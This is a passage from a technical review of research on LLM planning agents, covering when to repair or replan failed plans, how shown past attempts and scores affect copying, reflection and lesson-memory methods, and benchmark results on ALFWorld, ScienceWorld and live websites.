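The next step after diagnosing a failure is to decide how much of the plan to keep. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, November 2026) derives a rule for this from the costs of each option. The paper is purely theoretical, and its author works at an investment firm that specialises in AI.

Suppose n actions remain when something breaks. The *depth* of the damage, d, is the share of these actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. The three options have these values:

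- Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σδ_R(d)n
- Replan: V − c_P − σδ_P n
- Give up: W

V is the value of completing the best plan available. Δ(d) is the quality lost by patching the old plan instead of using the best one. c_R(d) and c_P are the penalties for computing a repair and a new plan. δ_R(d) and δ_P are the amounts by which the repair and the new plan change the old plan, per remaining action. σ is the penalty for each change, included because people may have approved the old plan or other agents may be relying on it. W is the value of giving up, for example by handing the task to a person.

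The value of repair falls as the damage gets deeper, while the value of a new plan stays the same, so the two cross at most once, at a threshold d*. Repair is better below d* and replanning is better above it. If σ is high enough, repair is better at every depth. If a new plan is worth less than W, the agent should repair shallow damage and give up when the damage is deep.

Depth depends on how the actions are linked. In a chain of n actions, where each needs the one before, a random break affects (n + 1)/2 actions on average, or 2.5 of the four steps in the egg plan. Two independent chains of two would lower the average to 1.5. These are worst cases, because the later steps may still be usable after a repair. If "find an egg" fails at the fridge, d is 1 because the other three steps all depend on it. But an egg from the countertop works just as well, and once the robot has this information,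 it can keep the rest of the plan.

### A worked case

Tewari illustrates the theory with n = 30, V = 40, c_P = 3, δ_P = 0.8, c_R(d) = 6d^1.2, Δ(d) = 8d^1.5 and δ_R(d) = 0.25d. Let the price σ be 0.25 and the value of giving up be 20. A new plan is then worth

40 − 3 − 0.25 × 0.8 × 30 = 31

whatever the damage. The value of a repair depends on how many actions the damage affects:

| Actions affected | Depth d | Computing the repair | Lost quality | Price of changes | Value of repair | Best choice |
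|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 38.0 | Repair |
| 15 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 33.6 | Repair |
| 24 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 28.2 | Replan |

The threshold is d = 0.65, so the agent should repair damage to as many as 19 actions. If a person could take over for a value of 32, a new plan would never be the best choice. The agent would repair damage to 17 or fewer actions and hand over to the person if more were damaged.

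Now let planning become cheap, as it does when a language model can write a plan in seconds. The threshold depends heavily on whether changes carry a price:

| Cost of a new plan | Price per change | Threshold d* | Most affected actions worth repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

When planning takes little compute and changes carry no penalty, a single broken action makes the agent discard the whole plan. Tewari proves the general result that the threshold for replanning approaches zero as c_P does, provided σ = 0 and a new plan is worth more than giving up. To prevent this, the penalty has to grow with the amount of change, because a fixed penalty would apply equally to repair and replanning.

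The theory also gives a value for diagnosis. Suppose the damage is equally likely to have a depth of 0.2 or 0.8. Without a diagnosis, the agent's best choice is to repair, with an average value of 33.1. If it knew the depth, it would repair in the first case and replan in the second, for an average of 34.5. Diagnosis is therefore worth up to 1.4, almost half the penalty for replanning. If the possible depths are instead 0.7 and 0.9, replanning is best in both cases, so diagnosis is worth nothing. This calculation assumes a perfect diagnosis, and the attribution methods above are far from that.

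Some of the assumptions fit language models badly. The basic theory assumes a new plan is the best one available, but a model that sent the robot to the fridge once may do so again. Tewari extends the theory with a chance that replanning fails, which makes replanning less worthwhile. A language model may also need as much effort to repair small damage as large damage, with no loss of quality. Then even an agent that faces no penalty for changing its plan would sometimes patch it.

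A 2026 benchmark of travel planners, cited by Tewari, gives some outside support for the broad pattern. Repairs kept 86 to 92 percent of an itinerary, while new plans kept 57 to 65 percent. Full replanning had the higher success rate only when several things went wrong at once and the strongest model did the replanning. Tewari did not fit any of the theory's parameters to these results, and nobody has measured σ for a real system.

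### Replanning too often and too late

Replanning also takes up a robot's time. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) tested BRACE, a controller that decides at each possible trigger whether to call the planner. It can require a minimum number of steps between calls, or make the robot follow a new plan for a while before replacing it. It also limits the length of the planner's input, and a separate module shortens the record to fit that limit.

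In a simulated navigation task, a robot that replanned without these limits always reached its goal, but 85.5 percent of its planning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline. BRACE with the shortening module cut this to 4.7 percent. The module alone cut it to 3.6 percent, while BRACE without the module stayed at 85.3 percent, so the improvement came from the shorter input. In another navigation test, replanning did not improve the robot's success rate, which was 53.3 percent both with no replanning and with 4.5 new plans per episode.

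In a harder task where simulated robots had to pass a shoe, robots that kept their first plan never succeeded. Robots that replanned without limits also failed every time, with about 30 planning calls per episode. BRACE with the shortening module succeeded in 80 percent of episodes. It made about 37 calls per episode, so replanning less often can't explain its success. It missed the deadline in only 4.6 percent of its calls, compared with 27.6 percent without limits. On a real robot arm picking up fruit, BRACE did replan less, 1.9 times per episode instead of 3.4, and succeeded in 10 of 25 episodes instead of 6.

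The clearest evidence on timing comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a simplified environment in which robots could block each other. They varied the waiting rules and how many steps the controller used to gather evidence of a deadlock.

| Controller | Success | Planning calls per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No BRACE | 5.0% | 167 |
| BRACE, evidence from 1 step, no waiting rules | 98.3% | 14 |
| BRACE, evidence from 1 step, at least 3 steps between calls | 81.7% | 23 |
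| BRACE, evidence from 3 steps, no waiting rules | 25.0% | 96 |
| BRACE, evidence from 5 steps, no waiting rules | 6.7% | 160 |

Reacting late was as bad as having no controller, and it also led to more planning, because the robots stayed in deadlocks and kept triggering new calls. The best version had no waiting rules, even though these were meant to prevent constant revision. In this environment, noticing the problem quickly reduced replanning more than forbidding it did.

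### How far to plan on a guess

An agent also replans often if its plans rest on guesses. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared two ways of planning when the agent can't see the whole environment. A cautious planner uses only facts it has observed, so it plans as far as the next unexplored room and then calls the model again. A bold planner guesses the missing facts, such as that the egg is in the fridge, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when the environment rejects an action.

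The main test had 100 problems in which the agent had to fetch a coin from a named room without knowing how nine rooms were connected. Some bold planners also received statistics, such as that one room lies east of another 86 percent of the time. Nearly every run succeeded, but the costs differed. These are averages over three language models:

| Planner | Rejected plans per problem | Model calls per problem |
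|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Bold, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Bold, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Without statistics, bold planning saved less than one model call per problem and caused almost three rejected plans. With statistics, it saved about two calls. The cautious planner never received the statistics, so part of that saving comes from better information rather than boldness.

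The models also treated the statistics almost as facts. In a variant where the model described the rooms in a formal language and a conventional program did the planning, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes restated a likely connection after observing that it didn't exist. Huang and colleagues tested only exact statistics, and wrong ones would presumably cause more errors.

They recommend bold planning when the planner has good background knowledge and mistakes are easy to undo, and cautious planning when a failed action has serious consequences. A mixed planner that started boldly and became cautious after a set number of failures had fewer plans rejected than the bold planner and made nearly as few model calls. To find the egg, the mixed planner would try the fridge first and then search the kitchen one place at a time.

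## Choosing what the next attempt gets to see

After diagnosing a failure, the loop has to select what to include in the next attempt's prompt. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, distinguishes stored attempts, reflections on those attempts, and general lessons drawn from many of them.

### The egg attempt in three forms

The simplest choice is to paste in the whole attempt with its score:

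```
Attempt 1
Plan: find an egg; take it; heat it in the microwave; put it on the table
go to fridge 1 -> The fridge 1 is closed. (reward 0)
open fridge 1 -> In it, you see a lettuce 1 and a tomato 2. (reward 0)
close fridge 1 -> You close the fridge 1. (reward 0)
open fridge 1 -> In it, you see a lettuce 1 and a tomato 2. (reward 0)
... (the same search repeats until step 50)
Task failed: step limit reached. Total reward: 0
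```

A reflection replaces this log with advice:

```
I searched only the fridge, and kept searching it after I had seen that
it held no egg. Next time I will open the fridge once, then check the
countertops, the cabinets and the table, one at a time.
```

A running list of lessons covers many tasks, so most of its entries come from other attempts. Each entry here has counts of how often it helped or misled the agent:

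```
[search-1] helpful 6, harmful 0: Search each place once, then move on.
[search-2] helpful 4, harmful 1: Eggs are usually in the fridge.
[heat-1]   helpful 5, harmful 0: Take the object before using the microwave.
```

The log keeps every detail, but most of them are useless. The reflection is much shorter, but its usefulness depends on how accurate its diagnosis is. The list can also be used in other kitchens, but its second entry, a rule that is usually true, would send the robot back to the fridge. None of the three gives the egg's location, because the robot never looked at the countertop.

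### Reflexion

Reflexion, the method of Shinn and colleagues, uses written advice. It works as follows:

1. A language model, the actor, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt.
3. A language model reads the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
4. The program adds the reflection to memory, which holds only the latest one to three.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the reflections in its prompt.

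The researchers tested it on 134 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-3. One evaluator was a simple rule that would soon have stopped the egg robot. It ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions.

With this rule, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds of learning. That was 22 percentage points better than retrying without memory, which stopped improving after about six attempts. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

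A reset in ALFWorld restores the same room, so what the agent learns about where objects are stays true. This probably explains part of the gain. In one example, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrongly attributed the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp. But it also noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and its second attempt succeeded.

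On questions that required reasoning over several Wikipedia passages, adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than adding only the latest raw attempt. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful.

Reflections also depend on a working checker. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60 percent in one try and 68 percent with Reflexion, which had the model write its own tests. Without the tests, it solved only 52 percent, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and went on to break it. With the tests but no written reflection, it solved 60 percent, the same as in one try.

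### Raw attempts with scores

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) left out the advice. Their prompt contained the task, an instruction, and the model's earlier answers, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number. In the main version, the instruction alternated between asking for an answer unlike all the earlier ones and asking for one with a higher reward. They conclude that language models do reinforcement learning in context, with fixed weights.

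One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. The same model, with a different prompt, scored every step from 0 (making 24 is now impossible) to 3 (making 24 is certainly possible). Another task was ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, which awards up to 100 points for reaching subgoals. GPT-4.1 mini attempted 30 of these experiments.

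| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Scored attempts, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Scored attempts, model chooses between the instructions | 84% | 87 |
| Self-Refine, which adds the model's written criticism | 47% | 83 |
| Memory-free retry | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |

These figures count the best attempt so far on each task. A Game of 24 problem counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts was right, so a user would need a reliable checker to identify the right answer. Reflexion did no better than memory-free retry on either task.

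In creative writing scored by GPT-4.1, a separate judge preferred the answers from scored attempts to Reflexion's 59 percent of the time and to answers from retrying without memory 94 percent of the time. On competition mathematics with several open models, scored attempts usually matched or beat Reflexion and Self-Refine. One exception was Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, which solved 80 percent of one problem set with scored attempts and 83 percent with Self-Refine.

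Another experiment tested whether the model could learn something it didn't already know. The model received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the answer. The best of 1,024 independent answers scored 0.44 and Reflexion reached 0.46, while showing the model its earlier attempts with their scores reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. The model seems to have used the reward here, although writing a longer abstract can also raise this score.

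Song and colleagues also found in control experiments that results got worse when they set every reward to 0, kept only the last three attempts, or removed the rewards and asked for a different answer each time. But setting every reward to 0 marks every attempt as a failure, and the third control changed the instruction as well as the rewards. None of these controls gave the model wrong but realistic scores. The experiments are therefore better evidence that showing the model scored attempts helps than that the scores themselves cause the improvement.

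An example prompt from a ScienceWorld task shows why it matters what the next attempt gets to see. The agent has to make water change state. In one attempt, it goes to the bathroom and focuses on the water in the toilet, which earns 69 points. It then gains 2 more by turning on a stove, and runs out of steps. In the next attempt, the agent starts with the same two actions and earns the same 69 points, but it never turns on the stove and fails again. It may have repeated those actions because they scored well, or just because they were in the prompt.

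### Flipping the scores

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations by changing the scores. The benchmarks were ScienceWorld and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the score is the share of tests passed. On 40 tasks from each, the open model Qwen-3.5-9B built up a memory of its own attempts. The scores in the prompt were true, random, absent, or flipped so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst.

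All four versions did clearly better than retrying without memory, by similar amounts. Flipped scores did slightly worse than true ones on the Python problems. True scores were not significantly better than random scores or no scores on any benchmark, but the tests can't rule out a moderate benefit. On HumanEval+, the 95 percent confidence interval for the advantage of true scores over no scores ran from −5.6 to +13.0 percentage points.

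In these runs, different scores could lead to different attempts and therefore different memories. The researchers next gave six models the same five attempts in every condition and changed only the scores. Of 360 combinations of a model and a Python problem:

- 213 did not improve on memory-free retry;
- 133 improved, but true scores did not beat both random and flipped scores;
- 14 improved and did best with true scores.

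Kwon and colleagues call the third group reward-sensitive. This is a rough measure because ties count as insensitive. If scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores would still come first by luck in at least a third of the 147 improved cases. They came first in only a tenth, so ties were probably common, and the count is little help in judging the size of the effect. In the earlier runs with growing memories, half of the improved MBPP+ tasks were reward-sensitive.

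### How showing an attempt leads to copying

The more informative experiment measured how much more likely an attempt becomes when the prompt includes it. For an attempt τ in a memory M, the measure is

Δ = log π(τ | task, M) − log π(τ | task, M without τ)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the attempt, and the logarithms are averages per token (a word or part of a word). A positive Δ means that seeing the attempt makes the model more likely to write it again. Qwen-3.5-9B saw ten attempts at each Python problem:

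| Scores in the prompt | Δ for the lowest-scoring attempt | Δ for the highest-scoring attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| True scores | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| True scores, except that this attempt's score is flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 |

A Δ of 0.416 makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. The scores change copying in the right direction, since a low score makes it less likely and a high score makes it more likely, but the effect is small. Kwon and colleagues compare a false high score with no score and put the reward's effect at 14 percent of the effect of showing the attempt, from (0.474 − 0.416) / 0.416. The gap between a false high score and the true low one is 0.114, or 27 percent of the effect of showing the attempt.

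They also sampled 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten attempts:

| Prompt | Programs that match an attempt |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 16% |
| Attempts without scores | 34% |
| Attempts with true scores | 31% |
| Attempts with every score set to 0 | 27% |
| Attempts with true scores and an instruction to try something different | 30% |
| Attempts and a written reflection | 18% |
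| Reflection only | 12% |

The 16 percent are coincidences, since the model often writes the same program twice. Neither marking every attempt as a failure nor directly telling the model not to copy reduced the copying much. Replacing the attempts with a reflection brought the rate of repeated programs below that 16 percent.

The order of the attempts mattered more than their scores. Moving the highest-scoring attempt to the end of the memory raised the model's rate of copying it from 3 percent to at least 13 percent, and adding five more copies raised the rate to 23 percent. Neither change made much difference for the lowest-scoring attempt.

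Kwon and colleagues also damaged the attempts. On the Python problems, shuffling the middle lines, mixing lines from two programs or inserting a random token left the average score at 0.24 to 0.25, about the same as with intact attempts. Substituting attempts at a different problem halved the score to 0.12. The model therefore needed attempts at the right problem, even if the programs didn't work.

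The researchers draw the same conclusion for ScienceWorld from weaker evidence. The planner scored −38.6 with shuffled attempts, −42.2 with intact ones and −43.0 with attempts at a different experiment. Intact attempts were hardly better than irrelevant ones, so there was little benefit for shuffling to remove.

### How far the result reaches

Kwon and colleagues ran their experiments with growing memories on a single 9-billion-parameter model and repeated only the ScienceWorld part on another, with 8 billion. Their larger comparison used six models, which were either open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters or small and mid-sized commercial models such as GPT-5 mini. They did not test any model known to exceed 100 billion parameters. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their Game of 24 result, so part of the disagreement may come from the models. Kwon and colleagues also limit their main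 claim to raw attempts, explicitly excluding reflections and lists of lessons.

Two results in the appendix suggest that presentation also matters. In ScienceWorld, flipping the scores did hurt performance when they were given as words from "failure" to "success" instead of numbers. When the model wrote a short thought before its program, it copied the highest-scoring attempt 5.7 percent of the time and the lowest-scoring one 1.3 percent, compared with 3.0 and 2.5 percent without the thought. This second test had no version without scores, so the model may have noticed which programs were bad without using the scores.

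Larger models seem less prone to copying mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a wrong solution in the prompt, asked the model to check it, and then had the model solve the problem. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 59 to 21 percent and that of GPT-5 from 91 to 85 percent. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99 percent. For the open models, labeling the solution as wrong did not eliminate the drop in accuracy on most tasks. When GPT-OSS-20B filtered out the bad parts first, its accuracy recovered to 46 percent.

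When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own last answer to reasoning problems, its answers got worse with each round, while a majority vote over independent answers got better. These problems were not planning tasks, but the repeated revision resembles a planner's revision loop.

### What a planner should see of its failed plans

Both studies found that earlier attempts at the same task helped on average, so they give no reason to discard the record. But a score of 0 next to a failed plan does little to discourage repetition, at least in small and mid-sized models, and showing the plan makes the model more likely to write it again. A revision loop is especially prone to this problem because it stops at the first success, so its memory contains only plans that the checker rejected.

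Copying part of a failed plan can still be useful, as with the first two actions in the water experiment. If the egg robot had found and heated the egg but dropped it on the way to the table, the log would contain three subgoals worth repeating. The log from the fridge contains nothing worth copying, so the reflection is the safer choice.

The score may also be more useful to the program that builds the prompt than to the model that reads it. Kwon and colleagues found that showing only the highest-scoring attempts worked better than showing only the lowest-scoring ones. The program could select the highest-scoring attempts, describe their results in words, and replace complete failures with advice. Neither study used plans made of subgoals, so this suggestion extrapolates from work on programs, puzzles and science experiments.

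### Running lists of lessons

A list of lessons from many tasks needs regular editing, but having the model rewrite the whole list after every task can erase most of it and lower accuracy. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from tasks that involve everyday apps. The list had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the list to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent that the agent achieved without a list.

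Their own system, ACE, stores lessons as separate entries with counts, like those in the egg example, and never rewrites the full list. One model call does the task and marks which entries were helpful or misleading, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into a few new or changed entries. An ordinary program then merges these into the list and removes duplicates.

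Small edits do not solve the whole problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave coding agents full control over their own notes while they worked through 400 steps of visual puzzles. All four agents improved at first and then got worse:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
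| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The lessons can reduce accuracy even when they come from correct solutions. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 puzzles without memory, but after repeatedly summarising the correct solutions to those same puzzles, it solved only 54 percent of them. The starting figure of 100 percent is inflated because the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model got right. In a fairer repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, accuracy on a single try fell from 58.5 percent without memory to 38.5 percent after ten rounds of summarising. In the original test, summarising all the solutions in one pass did not reduce accuracy, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

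A wrong lesson can also shape later attempts so that they seem to support it. If the list says that eggs are in the fridge, the robot starts every search there, and the next summary of its attempts may produce the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their remedy is to store only attempts and outcomes, write fresh advice for each new task when it seems useful, and delete the advice afterwards.

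This method of giving temporary advice was compared with two kinds of permanent memory, stored attempts and stored lessons, on new tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, using three models. Temporary advice beat both in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and stored attempts beat stored lessons in seven. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ScienceWorld, success was 34 percent with stored lessons, 44 percent with stored attempts and 53 percent with temporary advice. These memories carry experience from one task to another, so the results don't directly show what works best for a second try at the same task.

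Even when a list raises success, its content may not be the reason. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) damaged the memories of several existing systems to see whether their behaviour changed. Replacing successful attempts with unrelated ones hurt performance on most tasks that involved acting, while corrupting the written lessons usually made little difference. In one system whose memory contained only lessons, removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols had almost no effect. A proper test of the fridge advice would therefore include a control in which the robot gets nonsense in its place.

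## Rewriting the subgoals

The planner can use the record of a failed attempt in its prompt to change part of the plan or write a new one. *Local replanning* continues from the last subgoal that succeeded and revises what follows. *Global replanning* discards the old list of subgoals and writes a new one.

### The egg plan, revised twice

The robot searched the fridge until it ran out of steps, and the record shows that the fridge held no egg. Here are two possible revisions of its plan:

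| Original plan | Local revision | Plan written from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Find an egg | Find an egg outside the fridge, checking each place once | Visit every place in the kitchen once and note what is there |
| Take it | Take it | Take the egg nearest to the microwave |
| Heat it in the microwave | Heat it in the microwave | Heat it in the microwave |
| Put it on the table | Put it on the table | Put it on the table |

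The local revision is better here. Suppose the kitchen has 36 places to look and a single egg, which is equally likely to be in any of them except the fridge. With the local revision, the robot finds the egg after 18 visits on average. It then needs five more steps to take the egg, go to the microwave, heat the egg, go to the table and put it down, for a total of 23. The new plan needs 36 visits, one more to return to the egg, and the same five steps. That makes 42 of the 50 steps allowed, which leaves only eight for opening doors and drawers.

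A new plan is better than a local revision when the failure affects the order of the subgoals or several of them at once. Suppose the microwave in a real kitchen is broken, so the robot has to boil the egg. A local revision would replace "heat it in the microwave" with "boil it in a pot", and the robot would find the egg first and then wait for the water. With a new plan, the robot can put the water on first and look for the egg while the water heats.

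The choice between a local revision and a new plan also depends on whether the attempt is still running. If the robot is already holding a hot egg when something goes wrong, a local revision keeps that progress, while a careless new plan may send it to find another egg. After a reset, the egg is cold and back where it started, so the robot has to repeat every subgoal either way, and a local revision preserves only the wording that worked.

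### Four systems from 2023 and 2024

Most revision procedures in use today resemble a few early systems. Those systems ran on models that are now very weak.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, built DEPS for Minecraft, where getting a diamond requires at least 13 subgoals in the right order. DEPS revises its plan during the attempt:

1. The planner writes the subgoals as lines of code, each with the materials and tools it requires.
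2. A controller, trained to imitate recorded behaviour, tries the next subgoal.
3. If the controller fails, a program describes the situation in text, including what the agent is carrying and what kind of landscape it is in.
4. The language model explains the failure, for example that the agent has a wooden pickaxe but needs a stone one.
5. The model rewrites the plan with this explanation in its prompt.
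6. If several subgoals could come next, a separate network called the selector picks one that it expects to take few steps.

The selector learns from recorded attempts to predict μ(g, s), the number of steps needed to reach subgoal g from state s. It picks each candidate with probability

exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s))

where the sum runs over all the candidates g′. If one subgoal is 3 steps away and another is 5, it picks the nearer one 88 percent of the time. Doing the nearest subgoal first saves time, and in Minecraft a sheep that is close now may be gone later. The selector can choose only from subgoals that the planner has listed, so it can't invent an easier one.

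On 71 Minecraft tasks, DEPS nearly doubled the success rate of earlier language-model planners that used the same controller. Its planner never received a numerical reward. Wang, Cai and colleagues argue that a planner often can't correct its plan if it is told only whether a subgoal succeeded.

Also in 2023, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, in *AdaPlanner*, had the planner write its whole plan as a Python program. The code for each subgoal ends with an assertion, a test that stops the program if it fails. For the egg, the first subgoal might look like this:

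```
for place in likely_places:
    seen = robot.go_to(place)
    if "egg" in seen: break
assert "egg" in seen, "No egg found. " + robot.report()
```

When an observation fits the plan, AdaPlanner keeps its list of subgoals and calls the language model only to extract a detail for later steps, such as which of several eggs the robot has found. When an assertion fails, the model rewrites the whole program. It receives an error message with the failed subgoal, the robot's location, the object it is holding, and its last three actions with their results. It also decides where in the new program to resume, so the attempt continues without a reset.

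In the paper's example, the original program included a step to wash a lettuce that the robot had not picked up. The revised program had the robot take the lettuce and carry it to the sink, and execution resumed at the third subgoal. This is global replanning in that the model rewrites the full plan, but the robot keeps what it has already achieved.

On 134 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-3.5, AdaPlanner succeeded 81 percent of the time and Reflexion 53 percent. Much of this lead may come from writing plans as code, because AdaPlanner's success rate fell to 46 percent when Sun and colleagues replaced the code with ordinary English.

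### Revising after a batch, or one subgoal at a time

A lesson from a single failure may not apply to other tasks. If the robot eventually finds the egg on a countertop, the planner may infer that eggs are always on countertops. *AutoPlan* (Ouyang and Li, 2023) reduces this problem by revising only after a batch of four attempts at different tasks of the same type.

GPT-4 receives the log of each attempt and whether it succeeded. It summarises the attempt, identifies the flaws, and suggests changes to the flawed parts only. In another call, GPT-4 uses the summaries, flaws and suggestions from all four attempts to rewrite the plan for the whole task type. In the paper's example, the original plan for heating food used a toaster, and the revised plan used the microwave, the only appliance that can heat objects in ALFWorld.

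The average of four independent scores has half the standard deviation of a single score. AutoPlan doesn't calculate an average, but its planner can identify which faults recur across kitchens. Ouyang and Li found that larger batches made the revisions more stable.

AutoPlan revised its plan using 24 training tasks of each type, then used the final plan unchanged in new kitchens. It succeeded on 96 percent of heating tasks. Reflexion, also without human demonstrations, reached 52 percent, even though it could reflect and retry up to five times on each test task. Reflexion did better on tasks with two objects, with 88 percent against AutoPlan's 82. AutoPlan also received more feedback than success or failure, because the researchers had expanded ALFWorld's error messages to include possible causes.

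*One STEP at a time* (Nguyen and Shareghi, 2024) presents STEP, a system that issues one subgoal at a time instead of writing a complete plan in advance. The planner receives the task, the actions and observations so far, a list of completed subgoals, and lessons from earlier attempts. If the current subgoal is complete, the planner writes the next one; otherwise, it rewords the current one. It passes the executor only the lessons that are relevant to the current subgoal.

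Before the executor acts, an evaluator compares the proposed action with rules learned in earlier attempts. In the egg task, the evaluator would send the robot's second search of the fridge back for revision if it had a rule that searching there twice does not help find an egg. The evaluator also decides when a subgoal is complete. After the attempt, the language model uses the log and the final score to update the rules and suggest a strategy for the next attempt.

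STEP scored 67.4 out of 100 on ScienceWorld and beat the systems it was compared with on 11 of 18 tasks. It plans only one subgoal ahead, so an unexpected result never invalidates a long list of subgoals. But it also can't prepare for subgoals it hasn't planned yet, for example by heating water early for an egg it will later need to boil.

| System | What the planner receives | When it revises |
|---|---|---|
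| DEPS | A description of the situation after a failed subgoal; no numerical reward | During the attempt |
| AdaPlanner | An error message and a short report; no numerical reward | During the attempt |
| AutoPlan | Four logs, each marked as a success or failure | After each batch |
| STEP | Observations during the attempt; lessons written with the help of the final score | At every subgoal, and between attempts |

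The success of DEPS and AdaPlanner is therefore no evidence that planners can use numerical rewards.

### One round of replanning on live websites

The early systems changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from better subgoals. Aghzal and colleagues measured planning, execution and replanning separately on 104 live-website tasks, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store.

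Experts had already marked the intermediate states that each task requires. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano turned these states into short lists of subgoals, which the researchers checked and corrected. The corrected lists served as the human plans. In the main experiments, GPT-5 nano was also the planner, the executor and the judge.

The procedure had one opportunity for revision:

1. The planner reads the task and the homepage and writes subgoals, either in free text or in the formal notation PDDL.
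2. The executor works on one subgoal at a time, and the judge decides whether it is complete.
3. If the executor keeps failing at a subgoal, the planner sees the old plan, the history and the failure. It decides whether the old plan is salvageable.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner lists only the remaining subgoals. If it is no, it writes a complete new plan.

Replanning raised the share of completed subgoals and the share of successful tasks, for both free-text and formal plans. The researchers describe the improvement as substantial for GPT-5 nano, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little. The results combine local and global revisions, so they don't show which kind helped more. They also don't separate the benefit of a better plan from the benefit of another try.

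The revised plans were less like the human ones. A language model compared each plan with the human plan for the same task:

| | Free text, before | Free text, after | Formal, before | Formal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subgoals with an exact match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human subgoals split into several | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Human subgoals partly covered | 5.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
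| Human subgoals missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Planner's subgoals that match a human one | 70.6% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The paper's discussion reports that 79.6 percent of the subgoals in the original free-text plans were matched, but the paper separately reports that 29.4 percent were unmatched, which would make the matched share 70.6 percent.

After replanning, free-text plans became more fragmented and included more subgoals with no counterpart in the human plans. Formal plans instead lost subgoals, with the missing share rising from 2.2 to 14.5 percent. Some of this rise may come from the instructions, which require a planner that keeps its old plan to leave out subgoals the executor has already completed. A comparison with the full human plan could count those as missing.

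Similarity to a human plan is a weak measure of whether a revision is good, because a plan can become easier to carry out as it becomes less like a human one. By the time it replans, the model has seen more of the website, so it can write subgoals that fit the pages. Of the human subgoals that the planner split, 68 percent in free-text plans and 73 percent in formal ones went from impossible to achievable for the executor. But splitting a subgoal that was already compact could make it harder to achieve.

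### What a better plan can't fix

To test execution alone, Aghzal and colleagues gave the executor the human plans. It completed every subgoal in 38.5 percent of plans and succeeded at 36.4 percent of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2 percent of tasks with the same plans, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3 percent. All three are small, inexpensive models from 2025, and stronger models would presumably execute more of the plans.

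Nearly two thirds of the tasks thus failed even when GPT-5 nano had a good plan. Many of its mistakes had nothing to do with the subgoals:

- 34 percent of its actions changed nothing on the page.
- 32 percent of its attempts to open an address directly led to pages that didn't exist.
- Almost 17 percent of its actions took place outside the website it was supposed to use.
- In 10 percent of failures, it repeated the same action more than three times.

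Having the executor choose from a numbered list of possible actions, instead of writing out both the action and its target, reduced the share of invalid actions from 34 percent to 2 percent. However, the executor often chose arbitrarily from the list when it was uncertain.

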